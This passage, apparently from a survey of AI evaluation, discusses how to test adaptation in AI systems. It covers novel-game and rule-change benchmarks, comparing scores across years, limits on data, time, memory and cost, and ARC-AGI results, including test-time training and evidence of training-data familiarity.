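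*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on simplified versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these versions, and people played and corrected them. Each game takes about half an hour to make. Ten of the first 100 games are public, and the team plans to keep adding games as new ones reach the shops. The researchers compared seven models with 106 people, giving each player two minutes of game time. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. On 30% to 40% of the games, models scored below 1% of the human median, and they did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

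These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The games are also less novel than the private set suggests. People asked by Ying and colleagues to compare the copies with the originals rated their mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. The similarity was intended, but a model may have been trained on guides to the originals. A low score is still informative because the model failed despite this possible help, but a high score would be harder to interpret. Players can also add new rules to the copies, and these variants would test adaptation better.

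*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues that few game benchmarks establish whether a player needs a new mental model of the game, how quickly the player builds one, or how that model changes during play. A final score after two minutes gives only indirect evidence on those points.

### An artificial open world

Xu and Ren designed a test, the Artificial Open World, around Wang's definition. It is meant to make developers' experience useless. A program would generate a world with its own laws, and the developers would know how the program makes worlds but not which world the system will face.

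The generator first scatters positive and negative entities through a space, then gives every pair a law of interaction, such as an equation of motion with random coefficients. The form of the equation may also be random. Groups of entities combine into larger wholes with their own laws, which produces several levels. The laws at the lower levels stay fixed, while those at the higher levels keep changing. Xu and Ren compare this to the real world, where the physics of particles is stable but the weather is not. Finally, the tester puts the system into the world with a body it can move and senses that give it only a coarse view.

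A problem consists of the present state of the world and a target state, and the system has to find actions that lead from one to the other. It scores higher for solving a problem with fewer observations and in less time, and the tester can adjust the score for memory and computing. Three quantities describe its adaptation: how fast its performance rises, how high it gets, and how far it falls when the world's laws change. Xu and Ren propose combining them into one number but do not specify a function for doing so.

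After a test, developers are allowed to inspect everything that happened, because the next world will have different laws. To address the worry that developers will reverse-engineer the generator, Xu and Ren require that nobody can easily work out a world's laws from the outside. They also argue that general knowledge of the generator would do no harm, because the generator is supposed to resemble how the real world works, so a system that exploited this knowledge would also adapt well in reality.

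Much of the argument depends on that resemblance, and Xu and Ren offer little evidence for it. Randomly chosen equations may produce worlds that are mostly chaotic or mostly static, which would make them poor tests of adaptation. If human experience is worthless in these worlds, people may also do badly in them, and the usual comparison with human performance would then be a poor measure of human-level intelligence.

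Nobody appears to have built it. Xu and Ren left both the formal specification and the software to future work. In *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, Xu (2024) still argues that only a fully open world can evaluate intelligence, since a partially open one tempts researchers to build problem-specific skills. In practice, testers have only partially open and closed worlds, and Xu accepts that these can be useful if researchers examine the assumptions behind their systems.

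### Changing the rules during the task

The largest implemented effort of this kind was SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams built agents and six other teams tested them, with a firewall that kept the builders from learning what the testers would change. Each agent had to work in several domains, such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds. By the end, the agents had to cope with eight types of change.

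| What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Other agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
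| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

First, the adaptive agent trained on the normal version of a task. During the test, the rules changed at a time it did not know in advance. The testers put a baseline agent, which had no mechanism for handling novelty, through the same sequence. One score divides the adaptive agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it. Another is the adaptive agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change.

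Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the adaptive agent averages 60% after it. The agent's two scores are 60/80 = 0.75 and 60/(60 + 30) = 0.67, the second being its share of the combined win rates after the change. These averages don't prove that the agent learned anything, because it might have won 60% all along. The testers therefore calculated separate scores for the first and last tenth of the games after the change. If the adaptive agent won 20% at first and 75% at the end, with the baseline steady at 30%, its share would rise from 0.40 to 0.71.

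This precaution mattered. Holder and colleagues report that some agents were robust without adapting, because their methods never depended on what changed. Similarly, a player who ignores openings does no worse when the opponent adopts a new one. They also found that agents could recover without accurately detecting the change, and that describing the change did not help agents much. In a related study with an Angry Birds simulator, people handled the new physics better than the AI agents did.

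Changing the rules mid-task tests whether a system gives up beliefs that have become false, which a new game cannot test. It also lets the tester measure performance before and after the change. However, the builders in SAIL-ON knew the general categories of change but not the particular cases, so some of the novelty was of a kind they expected. *NovelGym* (2024) offers a reusable environment where researchers can add their own changes and compare different kinds of agents, including ones not built to handle novelty.

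### Comparing scores from different years

If testers keep replacing the tasks, they can't easily tell how much systems have improved. Suppose the best system scores 40% on one year's tasks and a newer system scores 55% on the next year's. The newer system may be better, or the new tasks may be easier. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem, which is one reason Chollet credits such benchmarks with driving progress. Bieger and colleagues say that scores from different tasks can be averaged only after correcting for each task's size and complexity. SAIL-ON's researchers found no clear way to measure difficulty in advance, partly because it depends on who is doing the task.

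The usual remedy is to score systems relative to people. Ying and colleagues set the median human score on each game to 100, and ARC-AGI-3 compares a system's moves with those of human players. If next year's games are harder for people, the human scores fall and the scale adjusts. But the two human baselines were collected under different conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 players came to a test centre in San Francisco, earned at least $115 per session plus $5 for each game they solved, and could spend 20 minutes or more on a game. The AI GameStore players worked online and had two minutes per game.

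Comparing models with human scores also adjusts only for how hard people find the games. Suppose a model gets 30% of the human score on 65 of 100 games and 1% on the other 35, a pattern close to what the GameStore researchers saw. The geometric mean, which they used to average scores, is 9%. If the model gets 1% on only 20 of the next 100 games and 30% on the rest, its average rises to 15%, although people may find the two sets equally hard.

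Testers can also put some of the old tasks into each new set, as exam boards do to compare one year's students with another's. If a new group does as well as an earlier one on these anchor tasks but worse on the rest, the new tasks are probably harder than the ones they replaced. But the anchors have to stay secret for years, and every use exposes them a little. If they leak, a system that has trained on them will score well on them and worse on the new tasks, so the tester will conclude that the new tasks are hard and wrongly adjust the system's score upward.

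It is safer to run the older system on the new tasks as well, because it cannot have trained on tasks written after it was finished, whereas a new model may have trained on last year's tasks. If the old system in the example scores 25% on the new tasks, the newer one leads it there by 30 points, not 15. This requires the old model to remain available and unchanged. Developers of commercial models may not guarantee that, but anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public. A full run on ARC-AGI-3 without an action limit can also cost tens of thousands of dollars.

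Once the old system scores zero on every task in the new set, even this method can show only that the newer system is ahead, not by how much. Comparisons over many years then require a series of intermediate systems, each compared with the next, and the errors add up with each comparison. Neither problem affects the ranking of systems that took the same test at the same time.

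## Limiting data, time and memory

A system with enough time can succeed even on a new task by trying every possibility, just as someone with a week can open a four-digit lock by trying all 10,000 combinations. A tester therefore has to limit the resources the system can use, or at least measure how much it uses. Thórisson points out that doing a task and thinking about it both take time and energy, so some limits are always present. The tester decides which limits are tight enough to matter.

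### What each limit measures

A system that is short of one resource can often make up for it with another. A test that limits one resource therefore measures how well the system uses that resource when it has plenty of the others.

| Resource | What a tight limit measures | What the system can spend instead |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | How much it infers from each case | Computation, to search for rules that fit |
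| Actions | How well it chooses what to try | Thinking time between moves |
| Clock time | How soon it has a usable answer | Faster hardware, or several copies at once |
| Computation | How much it gets out of each calculation | More examples, or more training beforehand |
| Storage | How well it chooses what to keep | Time, to work things out again |
| Money | The total of everything that has a price | Whatever is cheapest that year |

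Researchers have long limited data in Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program 100,000 steps of play, which the AI company VERSES equates with about two hours of human practice. In 2023 a program called BBF reached roughly human-level scores on average within that limit, so the benchmark no longer shows a clear gap between people and machines. VERSES has also used a limit of 10,000 steps. Within that limit, it compared two versions of a rival program, IRIS, one trained for two hours and the other for two days. A tester who counts only steps would treat the two versions as having the same budget, although one trained for 24 times as long.

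ARC-AGI-3 limits actions by stopping a model on any level where it has used five times as many moves as the median person. This saves money and barely changes the scores, because the scoring rule squares a model's efficiency, so a model that finished right at the cut-off would earn only 4% for that level. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the number of actions as a stand-in for data, time, computation and risk together. This works for data and risk, since every move reveals something and may go wrong, but it works badly for time and computation because the count ignores any reasoning between moves. Some human players also traded time for fewer moves. After finding a solution, they reset the level to finish it more efficiently, which usually made their sessions longer.

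Storage gets less attention than data or time. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, mentions that when someone tries to save a file to a full disk, the user decides what to delete, not the computer. A system that is finite in Wang's sense has to make such decisions itself. A tester can check this only if the system's memory fills up during the test.

### One run counted in actions, money and energy

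The choice of resource can reverse a comparison between a machine and a person. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 98.6% on the semi-private games at its maximum reasoning effort, using an adapter that preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

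Astra's run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game if it played each of the 55 games once. The human testers were paid $115 for a 90-minute session and attempted about nine games, which works out to about $12.78 per attempt, before the $5 bonuses. Astra therefore cost about 25 times as much per game as a person, although it did better when performance was measured by the number of actions.

The human figure is a little too favourable because it is the cost per attempt rather than per solution. At least two of a game's ten testers had to complete it, so each solution cost at most about $69, including the bonus. That is still less than a quarter of Astra's cost. Both figures exclude the cost of preparation, which was training for Astra and upbringing and schooling for the testers.

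ARC Prize also estimates the cost of the energy that a tester's brain uses. At 20 watts, a brain consumes 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. ARC Prize considers this a closer comparison with AI than the testers' pay, but it compares the cost of the brain's energy with OpenAI's retail price, which presumably also covers chips, buildings and staff. A proper comparison requires Astra's electricity use, which ARC Prize doesn't give. The gap is probably still enormous. If electricity made up only 1% of the $315, it would cost $3.15 per game, about 4,700 times as much as the brain's energy.

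It is unknown whether Astra or a person finishes a game sooner. People took a median of 8.1 minutes on a successful attempt, but for Astra, ARC Prize reports only that runs in OpenAI's adapter were about 3.7 times as fast as runs in ARC Prize's own standard harness.

### Reporting several budgets

A single score at a single cost also doesn't show how score and cost are related. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, both in the adapter and in the standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it selects.

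| Reasoning effort | Adapter: cost (nearest $100) | Adapter: score | Standard harness: cost (nearest $100) | Standard harness: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $23,500 | 96.7% | $49,800 | 35.2% |
| Low | $21,300 | 98.0% | $38,200 | 17.5% |
| Medium | $19,300 | 98.4% | $48,100 | 38.6% |
| High | $18,800 | 99.9% | $40,700 | 54.8% |
| Extra high | $18,100 | 98.4% | $37,300 | 59.3% |
| Maximum | $17,300 | 98.6% | $26,100 | 62.7% |

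In the adapter, the cost falls at every step as reasoning effort rises from none to maximum, probably because a model that reasons longer about each move wastes fewer moves. In the standard harness, the run without reasoning cost almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort and scored little more than half as well.

Effort is a setting in these rows and cost is a result, so the rows don't show how Astra performs under a series of budgets. To find out what Astra can do for $10,000, a tester would have to stop it at $10,000. One way is to record the score during a single long run each time the spending passes a mark, such as $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000. This shows what the system would have achieved if interrupted at each mark, and it comes closer to an environment that gives no warning. The other way is to announce a different limit before each of several runs. This shows how well the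 system plans around a known budget, which fits Wang's demand that a finite system manage its resources instead of merely spending them.

A curve of score against budget also shows whether a resource was scarce. If doubling the budget leaves the score unchanged, the system already had enough, and the test shows little about how it copes with a shortage. In the adapter, all six of Astra's scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so reasoning effort hardly seems to have been a constraint. Memory seems to have been one in the standard harness, where only the model's notes carried over between moves and it scored 36 points lower at the same effort setting.

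### When the world does not wait

Wang's real-time condition demands more than meeting a fixed deadline. The environment determines when an answer is needed, so a system must have some answer ready at any moment. *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes an algorithm that can't do this because it needs three seconds to solve a problem. A user who can wait only two seconds gets nothing, and waiting longer than three doesn't improve the answer. Anytime algorithms meet this part of the condition by producing a rough answer early and improving it until somebody stops them.

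Wang also suggests treating a solution's value as falling over time, and a tester can turn this into a score. Suppose a delivery planner finds a route of quality 50 after one second, 80 after five seconds and 90 after twenty, while the value of any route halves every ten seconds. The three routes are then worth about 47, 57 and 23, so the planner should stop after about five seconds. If the score ignored time, the planner would do better by continuing to twenty seconds.

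Turn-based tests remove both this time pressure and the interruptions that Wang's condition includes. Nothing happens in an ARC-AGI-3 game until the player moves, and no second game begins in the meantime. The ARC Prize Foundation chose this format because it wanted to test reasoning, not perception or reflexes. That's sensible for a test of how players discover rules, since otherwise a slow connection to a company's servers could lower a model's score. But a model can therefore score 100% without having to work in real time, as Wang's condition requires. Testers asked the human players to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. The Foundation's paper describes a limit on the models' actions but mentions no limit on their time.

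### Games that keep moving

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, argued in a 2025 talk that AI research has become too comfortable with turn-based simulations, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). His company, Keen Technologies, built a robot that plays Atari games with a real joystick while a camera watches the screen. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and first results. About 165 milliseconds pass between an image appearing on the screen and the joystick reaching its new position, roughly a human reaction time. At 60 frames per second, the game advances about ten frames in that time, not counting the time the program needs to choose an action. To save time, the program sends each action as soon as it chooses it, then learns before the next image arrives.

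The program learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in runs of five and a half hours. The researchers repeated each game at least four times, for a total of nearly 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. Performance improved on every game. Their graphs plot the average reward since the start of the run, so a reader can directly compare budgets of one hour and five hours. They didn't run the same program on a turn-based version, so the experiment shows that it can learn in real time but not how much worse it performs when the game doesn't wait for it.

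Javed and colleagues also let programs learn for six hours and then moved them to a second robot of the same design. With learning switched off, the programs did worse on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. When the researchers let learning continue after the switch on two of the games, performance improved again. The experiment is small, but it shows convincingly that a fixed skill can depend on details of timing that a turn-based test would never reveal.

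Real-time games are especially hard for large models, which take longer to choose an action. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer and colleagues (2025) run several copies of a model with staggered starting times. If a model needs two seconds per decision and the game needs ten actions per second, twenty copies starting a tenth of a second apart can keep up. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the time each decision takes. According to Mila's *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, they tested the method on Game Boy games such as Tetris and Pokémon, simulated at the frame rate people play at. In the two-second example, each action is still based on an image that is two seconds old, so the method works only if the game is fairly predictable over that time. Extra copies also cost money, so a test that limits only clock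 time will favour whoever can afford the most copies.

These programs learned by reinforcement on the games themselves, and their results are weak evidence of how a language model would perform when it may spend a minute on a single move. An Atari game would advance by 3,600 frames in that minute. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't predict how well it would play such a game in real time.

The experiments also never interrupt one task with another. A tester could give a system a long scheduling problem, then interrupt it at an unpredictable moment with a question it must answer within 30 seconds. The system would also do each task alone, for comparison. Suppose it scores 80 on the schedule and 90 on the question when it does them separately. Scores of 78 and 85 when the tasks overlap would mean it had divided its time well, while scores of 80 and 0 would mean it had ignored the interruption.

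### Learning with a bounded memory

Wang's own design, NARS, should do well under such limits, and researchers have tested a version called OpenNARS for Applications (ONA) against ordinary reinforcement learners. ONA puts incoming information in a fixed-size queue, where more urgent items replace less urgent ones. For each outcome, ONA keeps a fixed number of rules about what leads to it and discards the rules that predict worst.

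*Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) compares ONA with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. Both programs received the same information and had 10,000 steps to learn each task, with ten runs per program.

| Task and measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
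| Pong, share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without the stop action | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot, food collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference is in the first version of Pong. There, an action such as "left" starts a movement that continues until the program stops it, so what happens next depends on earlier actions that the current input doesn't show. Q-learning assumes that the current situation and action are enough to predict the next situation. It never learned to use "stop", while ONA did in seven of its ten runs. When Hammer removed the stop action, the difference almost disappeared. The grid robot result is less clear than the table suggests, because Hammer writes that Q-learning was slightly ahead at the end. *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (2022) reports that the two performed similarly overall and that ONA's results were more stable.

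This is respectable evidence that ONA can learn from limited data, although Hammer developed the system himself and compared it with a simple method from 1989. It is weak evidence about limited time and memory. The programs had a fixed number of steps rather than a fixed number of seconds, so thinking slowly did not hurt their results. In Pong they received only three signals about the ball (left, right or level with the paddle), so ONA probably needed little memory. ONA can also pursue several goals at once, but Hammer gave it a single fixed goal to keep the comparison fair.

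A harder test for memory is to change a task and later change it back. *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) tested ONA and four reinforcement learners this way on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Once a learner kept the pole up for an average of about four seconds over 100 attempts, the researchers reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the cart right. After the learner mastered that version, they restored the original controls.

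All five learners did far worse after the reversal. According to the paper's abstract, only ONA returned to its original level when the old controls came back. But according to the discussion section, two of the others, both forms of Q-learning, reached the success mark faster after every change, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. ONA also had only five runs, while most of the other learners had 30. Eberding and colleagues justify this by saying that ONA behaves deterministically, but it explores partly at random, and its runs in Hammer's Pong experiment ended quite differently from one another. The evidence that ONA has better memory is therefore suggestive at best.

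In the same study, one of the reinforcement learners trained on the normal task for 250 attempts, then on the reversed task for between 250 and 1,000, and then on the normal one again. The longer it had trained on the reversed task, the worse it did when it returned to the normal one. Learning the reversed task had apparently overwritten the old skill.

### Whether computation should count

Legg and Hutter's objection to resource limits applies most directly to computation. In a passage that Wang quotes in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, they argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for doing so with a smaller brain. Wang replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources work in fundamentally different ways, and that adding resources to a limited system doesn't necessarily make it more like an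 unlimited one.

Falling prices strengthen the objection, at least against counting money, because a measure of intelligence shouldn't change when a company cuts its prices. If the cost of Astra's run fell tenfold every year, the run would cost less per game than a human attempt after about 17 months, even if the model made the same moves after the same reasoning.

If a test counts actions but ignores computation, a program can try a million possible rules internally, make one well-chosen move, and have the same action count as a player who understood the game at once. ARC Prize observes that brute-force methods still need many more actions than people do, but this applies only to systems that search by making moves in the game.

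Some researchers consider low computation central to the problem of intelligence. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who co-wrote *Physical Atari*, left Keen Technologies in 2026 to start Oak Lab with his co-author Khurram Javed. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, they aim to build an agent with a trillion adjustable numbers that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. The agent is still a goal. Their methods learn from each moment of experience as it comes, without storing it for later practice, whereas the Atari robot's program kept a store of past experience to relearn from. A test that limited energy and storage would reward this kind of progress, which counting actions alone would miss.

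The two sides are partly answering different questions. Counting actions is enough to find out whether a system can learn a game from little experience, so Astra's result stands whatever the run cost. Under Wang's definition, the system must also cope when it lacks the resources to consider every possibility. But the definition doesn't specify how much computation is too much. If computing becomes cheaper, a tester can set harder tasks until the limit matters again.

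The practical solution is to set the limit in units that don't depend on market prices, such as operations, energy or seconds on a named machine, and to report the price separately with its date. Repeating the test on the same machine a year later would then cost less but give the same score, unless the system had changed.

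## Learning a rule from a few examples in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019 as ARC, limits examples more strictly than most tests. Each puzzle has a few demonstration pairs, typically three, and at least one test input. A pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for each test input. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

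Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different logic. A solver needs only basic notions that children acquire by about age four, such as what an object is and how to count a few of them. No language or facts about the world are required. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps this format but has more complex rules.

### One puzzle in words

An invented puzzle shows how the pairs narrow down the rule. Each input has two blue shapes on a black background. In the first pair, a two-by-two square on the left turns red, while a single cell on the right stays blue. The rule could be that the shape on the left turns red, that the square does, or that the largest shape does.

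The second pair has the same square on the left and a five-cell L, four cells tall and two wide, on the right. This time the L turns red, which rules out both "left" and "square". The rule could still be to redden the tallest shape. The third pair has a vertical bar of five cells beside a block three cells wide and two tall. The block turns red although the bar is taller, so the simplest remaining rule is to redden the shape with the most cells.

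The test input has three blue shapes of three, seven and five cells. In the correct output, the seven-cell shape is red and nothing else has changed. No demonstration has three shapes, so the solver has to extend the rule slightly. It gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong.

Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but they may not have been typical. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a separate study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. The 100% often quoted for people is therefore a combined score that no individual need have reached.

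### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search. The software tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as cropping a grid or recolouring an object, and kept those that turned every demonstration input into its output. The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the sequence, because 100 operations make a million possible sequences of three and ten billion of five.

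During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The ARChitects team won first prize with a language model that scored 53.5% by training further on each puzzle during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within ARC Prize's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on about three quarters of the public training puzzles.

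The version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. It differed slightly from the December model, but the drop is too large for that difference to explain much of it. Whatever o3 had learned about the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles helped very little with harder rules in the same format. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly.

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
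| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Semi-private | 54% | about $31 |
| February 2026 | Search over many candidate answers | Semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Semi-private | 92.5% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 95.8% | – |
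| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's offline system | Private | 91.25% | – |

The December 2025 score for Opus 4.5 comes from ARC Prize (2025), and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the search system. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the figures for the two GPT models and also lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

Chen's result comes from the 2026 competition. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that ARC Prize released the results on 4 December and that four teams passed the 85% target. Chen's score is the most informative in the table because ARC Prize keeps the private puzzles away from companies' servers. Entries run without internet access on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors and have 12 hours for all 240 hidden puzzles (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*), an average of three minutes per puzzle. Faisal doesn't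 describe Chen's method, so we can't tell from the score alone how much the system learned during those minutes.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that closing the remaining gap in accuracy was mostly a matter of engineering, while closing the gap in efficiency still needed new ideas. They were right about accuracy, but Chen's result suggests that they were too pessimistic about cost, unless the system contains the new ideas they had in mind.

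### How a system adapts to a single puzzle

Test-time training turns the demonstrations into practice problems. In the invented puzzle, the software would hide each pair's output in turn and have the model predict it from the other two pairs. Three practice problems are too few, so the software also rotates and mirrors the whole puzzle. This gives eight versions of each problem, or 24 in all, and swapping colours produces many more. The rule remains consistent because every grid in the puzzle changes in the same way. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the correct output more likely.

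The ARChitects' model then generated every answer whose probability exceeded a cutoff. To choose among them, it estimated each one's probability when the puzzle was rotated or mirrored. NVARC, the 2025 winner, follows the same design with a model of at most four billion weights and trains a small set of additional weights for each puzzle.

Chollet and colleagues treat this as one kind of refinement loop, a process that repeatedly uses feedback to make a program slightly better. Other loops revise a written program without changing the weights. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the company Poetiq has a language model write code for each puzzle. Its software then runs the code, checks the result, fixes errors and combines several independent runs.

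In the invented puzzle, a first program might color the shape on the left red, which would pass the first pair but fail the second. A revision that colors the tallest shape red would fail the third pair, and one that counts cells would pass all three. But a program that compares only the first two shapes it finds would also pass all three, and it would fail the test if the seven-cell shape came third. Nguyen and Trinh also warn that a program can reproduce every demonstration and still fail on the test input.

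Loops are expensive. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but each puzzle cost 38 times as much. Reasoning models also check and correct their own work without outside software, sometimes more than they need to. Chollet and colleagues mention a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

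All of this counts as learning in a narrow sense, because the system uses its experience (the demonstrations) to deal with a later situation (the test input). Test-time training stores what the system learns in the weights, while a loop around a frozen model stores it in a program and a record of failed attempts, which makes the loop a form of in-context learning. In both cases, the system's lifetime for the purposes of Wang's definition is usually one puzzle. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes the standard procedure for test-time training, in which each puzzle starts from the same saved model and the software discards the changes before the next one.

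### How much of the score was preparation

A system may have done most of its learning before the test. The top competition systems of 2024 and 2025 trained on generated puzzles. One of them, NVARC, used 3.26 million samples, including altered copies, which is more than 3,000 times the number of public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 (1,000). A system that recognises a hidden rule from its training is showing skill more than adaptation.

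Gemini 3 provided a different kind of evidence. ARC Prize gives models the grids as plain numbers, and its instructions mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6)", which matches the colour numbering in ARC's public files. A lucky guess is unlikely, because assigning ARC's ten colours to the numbers at random would give only a 1-in-90 chance of getting both right. The numbering common in computer terminals can't be the source either, since 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan there.

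The transcript is convincing evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden puzzle. ARC Prize published the training puzzles so that systems could learn from them. The transcript also doesn't show how much the familiarity helped, and Chollet and colleagues can't say either.

Nguyen and Trinh's experiments give some reason to doubt that more training always helps. They started with the released NVARC model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised the average to 31.72%. They also built 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules and checked that simple shortcuts could not solve them. A model trained on the real puzzles and all of these scored 28.61%, no better than the original.

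This evidence is limited because NVARC had already trained on millions of samples, and the generated puzzles were unlike the real ones. Input and output had the same dimensions in only 10% of the generated pairs, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. Scores from repeated runs of the same NVARC set-up had a standard deviation of about two points, so even the gain from real puzzles is modest.

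Comparing results from a single model is more helpful. ARC Prize tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on the semi-private puzzles, where it scored 22.8% at low reasoning effort and 42.4% at extra high effort. Both runs used the same weights, and therefore the same preparation, so the difference of almost 20 points came from work done during the test. Preparation may have made that work possible, but the model was evidently doing more than recalling answers.

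None of this shows how GPT-6.2 Astra would score if it had never encountered ARC. Measuring that directly would require training a copy without any ARC material, which outsiders can't do. An easier experiment would keep the hidden rules but change the presentation, for example by replacing numbers with unfamiliar symbols or square cells with hexagons. A large drop in score would suggest that the model depended on the familiar format, but a small drop wouldn't rule out that it had already practised similar rules.

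### Solvers that start with less

Researchers can also limit preparation by building systems that start with almost no knowledge. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is the most extreme case among neural networks. For each puzzle, its 76,000 weights start at random values and it trains on that puzzle alone. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

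CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the whole puzzle. In the invented example, a list of every cell that turns red would be longer than the instruction to colour the largest shape red. CompressARC trains a network to encode the grids compactly, then uses it to fill in the missing output. The designers still built some priors into the network's structure, which treats rotated or recoloured versions of a puzzle alike.

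| System | What it has before the test puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Network structure only | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's small transformer | Training on other ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | Training on ARC and similar puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Simplified TRM | Training on ARC and similar puzzles | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| VARC | Training on ARC puzzles and generated variants | 60.4% | – |
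| AlexNot | Hand-written search and pattern-matching | – | 13.33% |
| Unnamed model with 76 million weights | Training from scratch, data unknown | – | 35.69% |

These systems have far fewer priors than a language model, but describing them as trained "from scratch" can be misleading. TRM has seven million weights and improves its answer in up to 16 steps. Its simplified version, from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), makes 100,000 passes through its training data. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treats the grids as images and describes VARC as trained solely on ARC data. But according to *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, the original VARC also used RE-ARC, a collection of programs that generate new examples that follow the training puzzles' rules.

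In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. If the 67 cents covered all 400 public evaluation puzzles, each cost less than a fifth of a cent. The model was not trained on any text, so we can reasonably conclude that a system can solve nearly half of ARC-AGI-1 without general knowledge from the web.

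In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, which searches for a program that describes the puzzle compactly, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. It has no neural network and takes 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare its score of 13.33% with the top three 2025 entries' scores on private puzzles, but AlexNot earned its score on public puzzles, which the developers could have studied while writing the detectors.

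A combination of AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53% on hidden puzzles, while the released NVARC model averages about 29% alone. Case and Danger take the combined score as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. They may be right, but a difference of two or three points is close to the normal variation between runs.

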